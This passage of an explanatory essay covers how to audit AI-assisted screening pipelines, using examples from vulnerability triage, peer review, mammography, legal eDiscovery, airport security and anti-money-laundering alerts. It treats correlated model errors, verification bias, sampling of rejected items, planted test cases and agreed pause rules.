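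Finding qualified people is the usual obstacle. ICLR notes that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts. ACL Rolling Review has broadened its requirements for reviewers and plans to pair newcomers with mentors, which adds capacity but probably also errors until the newcomers have learned. CNCF asks companies to lend their experts to the open-source projects they depend on and to pay for professional triage. It also reports that writing and releasing fixes is beginning to be a bottleneck for Kubernetes, one of the better organised projects. Projects in that position will gain little from more checkers unless they also add people to write fixes.

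### A second AI that sorts the first one's flags

Since few people are available to check the flags, a team may have another AI model screen them first. CNCF suggests that a model first compare each report with the project's threat model and discard those out of scope, and that the system then try to reproduce the flaw in full. TMLR has begun giving every submission one AI review, limited to soundness, alongside its human reviews.

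Suppose a second model checks the 1,000 flags and rejects 80% of the false ones and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. If its errors are independent of the first model's, reviewers receive 270 true flags and 140 false ones, so 66% of the flags they check are true, up from 30%. But suppose 40% of the false flags come from a mistake that both models make. All 280 of those get through, along with 84 of the other 420 if the second model still rejects 80% of them, and only 43% of the flags reviewers check are true. In both cases, reviewers never see 30 of the true flags.

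How much a second model helps therefore depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first, and the evidence on this from mammography is only indirect. On Norwegian screening data, four AI systems distinguished cancers from healthy scans almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.921 and 0.928. The researchers suggest that AI reading on its own may have reached a plateau. The systems could score this similarly whether they missed the same cancers or different ones, so a team can't use these scores to choose a second model.

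In a comparison of two versions of one system, the newer version was better at recognising the cancers that radiologists had found, but both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers, the ones radiologists had missed. An upgrade or a second copy from the same maker may therefore add least on the cases where a team most needs help.

People and AI seem to miss different things. In PRAIM, radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among scans that the AI had tagged as normal.

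A team can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap by having people carefully check a sample of the first model's flags, then running the second model on the false ones and on ordinary harmless items. If the second model wrongly accepts 10% of the ordinary items but 45% of the false flags, the two models share many mistakes. Reproducing the flaw is a better second check than another model's opinion because the result depends on how the program behaves, as long as the test attacks the real program and not a copy.

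A human check may also depend on AI more than a manager realises. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers could use language models in limited ways, and others could not use them at all. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. But in a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rules admitted to a forbidden use. Because this rule-breaking made the two groups more alike, the experiment can't show that AI help has no effect. It also means that two reviewers who seem independent may have asked the same model.

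AI can also check an item before anyone submits it. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives authors private feedback. When ICML offered it, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This figure is self-reported, and people who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Checking papers this early takes no reviewer time and doesn't reject any of them. But it may also make weak papers look more polished, and curl's maintainers found that well-written wrong reports take longer to dismiss than obvious junk.

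If a team does use a second AI, it can limit the damage by having the model reorder the flags instead of deleting them. A true flag that the model misjudges is then at the bottom of the list, where a reviewer with spare time or a spot check can still find it.

### Slowing the search

The last resort is to produce fewer candidates. Cutting strong and weak candidates alike wastes most of what AI offers. If the tool in the example ran one week in five, it would raise 200 flags. About 60 would be true, and careful review would pass 57 of those. Running the tool all the time and reviewing the top 200 flags passes 133 for the same review effort. Producing fewer candidates makes sense when the ranking is no better than chance, or when unchecked flags do harm by going stale, leaking to attackers or bringing in duplicates.

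A team can instead narrow the search to the places that matter most and extend it only when the queue is short. CNCF suggests asking a model to rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain a vulnerability and then searching them in that order, which also reduces computing costs. The team won't know about flaws in the files it hasn't searched, and attackers can still search those files.

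ACL Rolling Review has gone furthest in tying intake to capacity. From October 2026, each paper needs a qualified person who will review or chair for the service. One person can support at most two papers, which commits them to up to ten reviews, and must vouch that each paper is good enough to be considered at a leading conference. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for any remaining reviewing capacity, and the service rejects those that lose without reading them.

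A lottery discards good papers at the same rate as bad ones, so it doesn't increase the proportion of good papers among those reviewed, as a good ranking would. But a ranking needs a reliable score that takes little work to produce, and people find out which papers are good by reviewing them. An AI model's mistakes also can't affect the lottery. And because the papers are picked at random, the service can use their acceptance rate to estimate how many good papers it is turning away.

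## Auditing each stage for hidden errors

A lottery rejects papers at random, so the accepted ones show what the rejected ones were like. Every other filter rejects items that differ from those it accepts, so an organisation has to check the rejected items to learn how many it rejected by mistake.

In a 1985 study, Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that 79% of what the searchers retrieved was relevant, and that people often wrongly take such a figure to mean they have found nearly everything.

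### Why checking accepted items is not enough

Accuracy figures for a stage are biased when people check mainly the items it passed on, a problem statisticians call *verification bias*. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood level of the protein PSA is above a set limit, so they know little about how many men below the limit have cancer.

Suppose the company with the code tool learns the truth about all 5,850 flagged pieces of code but only about one in a hundred of the 94,150 rejected ones.

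| | All pieces | Pieces the company checked |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with a flaw | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged, sound | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Rejected, with a flaw | 100 | 1 |
| Rejected, sound | 94,050 | about 940 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99.9% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 84% |

The tool falsely appears to catch almost every flaw and to flag most sound code. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same two distortions in medical research that leaves out unverified patients.

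If the company chose its one in a hundred at random, it can multiply those counts by 100 and the estimate will be right on average. But another random draw could easily contain zero or two flaws, which would put the tool's sensitivity at 100% or 82%, respectively. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, reports that such corrections are inadequate for tests that miss few cases.

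Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking accepted items alone, however many, cannot put a useful limit on the number of misses. The 94.2% of Anthropic's reviewed findings that were valid and the 90% accuracy of the names sampled from Lavender's list therefore don't measure misses.

Comparing several methods reveals some errors but can miss those the methods share. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of choosing papers for a literature review against 316 papers that the researchers had confirmed as eligible. A later AI run picked out 13 papers that none of the four methods had selected. Nobody knows whether those 13 were eligible, and an eligible paper that all four methods missed would not have counted as an error for any of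 them.

### Sampling every pile

Lawyers have one of the most developed procedures for auditing rejected items. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side requests, and software now sorts collections that are too large to read. To test what the software discarded, lawyers draw an *elusion sample*, a random selection of the discarded documents. *Elusion* is the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

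The court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), from a federal court in Illinois, requires samples from other piles too. An expert checks 500 documents that the review accepted, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. Grossman was the court's special master, an expert who helps to manage a case. She and Cormack later published a model version with samples of 400, 400 and 1,600. The same steps work in other fields:

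1. Divide all the items into piles according to where they left the process, such as confirmed by a checker, rejected by a checker and rejected by the tool.
2. Draw a random sample from each pile.
3. Shuffle the samples together and hide the earlier verdicts and scores.
4. Ask a qualified person who did not make the first decision to judge each item, using evidence that the earlier stages did not rely on.
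5. For each pile, multiply the share of true items in the sample by the size of the pile.
6. Examine each miss to see how serious it is and which stage made it.

In the code example's narrow search, the tool and the checker together pass on 855 of the 1,000 flaws. An audit might produce these results:

| Pile | Size | Sample | Flaws in the sample | Estimated flaws in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
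| Confirmed by the checker | 1,350 | 400 | 253 | 854 |
| Rejected by the checker | 4,500 | 400 | 4 | 45 |
| Rejected by the tool | 94,150 | 1,600 | 2 | 118 |

The estimated sensitivity of the whole process is 854 ÷ (854 + 45 + 118), or 84%, close to the true 85.5%. But the last sample could easily have contained from zero to four flaws, which would have put the estimate anywhere from 95% to 75%.

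Low elusion, like a high share of correct rejections, is weak evidence when relevant documents are rare, so Grossman and Cormack compare the number of relevant documents missed with the number found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) also criticises the idea that the software needs this test but keyword searches and human reviewers don't.

### How many rejected items to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen rejected items and finds no errors. If 1% of the rejected items were errors, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. By the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* checks without an error is about 3 ÷ *n*, at the same 95% confidence. Drug safety researchers use this rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific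 underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

With an upper limit of 1% on errors among rejected items, 1,000,000 rejected items could still include up to 10,000 misses. In the code example, the same limit would allow about 940 missed flaws in the tool's rejected pile, more than the 900 the tool found, so the tool's sensitivity could be as low as 49%.

The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked before they trust a count of zero. If the auditor would notice only 70% of errors and finds none in 300 checks, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

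The required sample grows quickly as errors get rarer. The table shows how many items an auditor must check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident about a pile of 1,000,000.

| Number of misses to rule out | Items to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 300 |
| 1,000 or more | 3,000 |
| 100 or more | 30,000 |
| 10 or more | 260,000 |
| Even one | 950,000 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that any sampling plan needs a number of checks roughly proportional to *N* ÷ *m* to rule out *m* misses among *N* rejected items, even if the auditor adjusts the plan along the way.

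The legal profession has often overlooked how large a sample it takes to measure rare errors. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points. That margin is useless when only 0.1% of the discarded documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack give the example of asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis today. Probably nobody would say yes, which would show only that fewer than 57,000 Canadians did, while the real number is about 617.

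Random sampling cannot reliably rule out an error that is both rare and serious, such as one missed intrusion among millions of discarded alerts. Grossman and Cormack recommend also searching the rejected items for particular kinds that people can anticipate. In security, that might mean looking for traces of a newly discovered type of attack. Such searches can find individual misses, but they can't show how many remain.

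### Looking just below the threshold

An auditor can also sample the items just below the threshold. These are the most likely misses, so a small sample can show whether the threshold is too high. The auditor can't use this sample to estimate the total number of misses, because items further down the list are less likely to be true.

U.S. Bank checked for missed cases and then ignored what it found, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. The bank's software looked for transactions that might involve money laundering, but the bank capped the number of alerts, largely to match what its roughly 30 investigators could handle. From 2007, it also had investigators check samples from just below the cut-off. In November 2011, staff concluded that, on average, half the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a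 suspicious activity report to the authorities.

Some employees wanted to lower the threshold. Instead, the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps. A later review of only part of the period led it to file more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million.

### Who should do the checking

Knowing which pile an item came from influences even conscientious reviewers, and the order in which they see the items can too, so the legal protocols shuffle the samples and hide the earlier verdicts. Reviewers can usually judge a legal document afresh from its text alone. In other fields, the auditor needs a separate source, such as a test of the running program or a recent image of a building, to catch shared errors.

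In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), AI models chose which studies to include in a literature review, and an engineer then judged 322 of the records without seeing the models' decisions. The models had excluded two of the 53 records the engineer included, a miss rate of 3.8%, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 13%.

Miss rates also depend on who does the checking. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-examined a law firm's test of two ways to sort 45,004 documents. Measured against one expert's judgement of 1,000 random documents, a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant ones and an older machine-learning process found 64%. But junior lawyers made the final decisions in the older process, and they had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. When Cormack and Grossman applied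 the junior lawyers' decisions to the AI tool's results as well, the share of relevant documents it found fell to 59.5%.

Cormack and Grossman hold the trademark on a rival method, so they have an interest in the comparison. The expert's sample also contained only 73 relevant documents. The disagreement is not unusual. In an earlier study they cite, the same expert judged the same documents at different times, and the two sets marked relevant overlapped by only 60% to 81%.

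An auditor's disagreement with the first decision does not prove an error. A third person can settle disagreements on important items. A team can also have a second auditor judge some of the sample to learn how often careful people disagree. If two auditors disagree on 8% of items, a 9% disagreement rate with the original reviewers is not alarming. Such independent checks are uncommon. According to *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), lawyers seldom meet the conditions for a valid estimate.

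### Planting known cases

When true items are rare, audit samples contain few of them, so auditors learn little about whether a reviewer is paying attention. Airports address this by inserting pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners also see threats more often as a result, which should reduce the prevalence effect. Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

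Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied one European airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Screeners there detected 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images and estimated from the ratings that 34% of such images were unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would leave them. When the threat was among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when it was inside a bag.

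Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the inserted images also do well on a separate certification test.

*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports had sent no results for inserted images in one year. At some airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had switched off the image-insertion function because it did not work with new X-ray machines.

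The TSA also had local staff organise covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports in 2015, the screeners did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports said they struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings more often with the local organisers.

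In other processes, the best cases to plant are real items that the process once missed, with identifying details changed. Some should come with a wrong "harmless" verdict from the AI, to test whether reviewers still check the items themselves. Someone must remove each planted case before the next stage acts on it.

### Tracing errors back to a stage

Some errors come to light through events such as a break-in or a cancer that appears between screening rounds. Someone should then work out whether the search covered the item, whether the tool flagged it, whether a checker rejected it and how long it waited. The 2024 audit had already turned up the first flaw in PHP2Shell, so a better search tool would not have helped. These events are a biased sample because they leave out errors that have done no visible harm.

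### Figures to keep for each stage

A team can track six figures for each stage and watch for these signs of trouble:

| Figure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Arrivals | The number hardly changes, perhaps because a cap is hiding the rest |
| Completions | They rise quickly while staff and tools stay the same |
| Time per item | It falls as arrivals rise, or is the same for easy and hard items |
| Overturned decisions | Reviewers reverse far fewer of the tool's verdicts than the audit finds wrong |
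| Age of backlog | The oldest items keep ageing while the average time for finished items looks good |
| Errors found later | There are none at a stage that nobody audits |

Approval rates that never vary are another warning sign. If a reviewer judges 200 items a week and approves about 90% of them, chance should usually move the weekly rate by a couple of percentage points. A rate that stays at 90% for months suggests that the reviewer is working to a quota or not judging each item. This comparison works only for individual reviewers, because chance barely moves the rate across 20,000 items.

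### Agreeing in advance when to pause

People should agree on what counts as a bad audit result before they see it, because afterward they are tempted to explain it away. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) advises research teams to decide how many relevant papers they can accept losing before they let AI screen the literature, and to give the work back to people if the AI can't stay within that limit. Under the Illinois court order, if the rejected piles still contain many relevant documents that matter and aren't duplicates, the review must continue and the parties must repeat the test if necessary. The special master decides any disagreement between the two sides.

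A numerical rule needs testing before anyone relies on it. Suppose the code company checks 1,600 of the tool's rejected pieces each quarter and pauses new scans if it finds five or more flaws. At the usual error rate of about one in 940, the rule would cause a needless pause about 3% of the time. It would trigger a pause more than 90% of the time if the error rate rose fivefold, but only about 25% of the time if the rate doubled.

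The company also needs a rule for backlogs, such as pausing the least productive source when any serious flag has waited more than two weeks. It should still accept urgent reports during a pause, because attackers will keep searching. After changing the tool, the company needs a new random sample before restarting, because it may have tuned the tool to the errors in the old sample.

The person who can order the pause should see the audit results directly. According to FinCEN, the chief compliance officer at U.S. Bank removed references to the alert caps from a presentation meant for the chief executive.

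### The cost in reviewers' time

Audits take time from the same skilled people whose shortage created the queue. At eight of ten airports, TSA staff told GAO that they sometimes struggled to both cover the checkpoints and complete the required training. The Illinois order lets the side handing over documents object that the samples are too burdensome.

If auditing an item takes as long as checking a flag, the code company's 2,400 audit checks would add 41% to the work of checking 5,850 flags. If that many flags arrive every month and the audit is quarterly, it would add 14%. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of items. If 1,600 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is the same for 100,000 items as for 10,000,000, although the same rate would mean a hundred times as many misses in the larger set.

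Time for auditing can come from the bottom of the ranked list, where reviewers find the fewest true flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 flags, reviewers found one true flag every 1.75 hours during the second hundred hours of careful review, so if they spent ten of those hours on auditing, they would find about six fewer true flags.

A volunteer who maintains a project alone might have time to recheck 30 rejected reports carefully each quarter. If a fifth of rejections were wrong, those checks would almost certainly find at least one mistake. But even if all 30 were right, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, so a clean result would be no reason to check less carefully.
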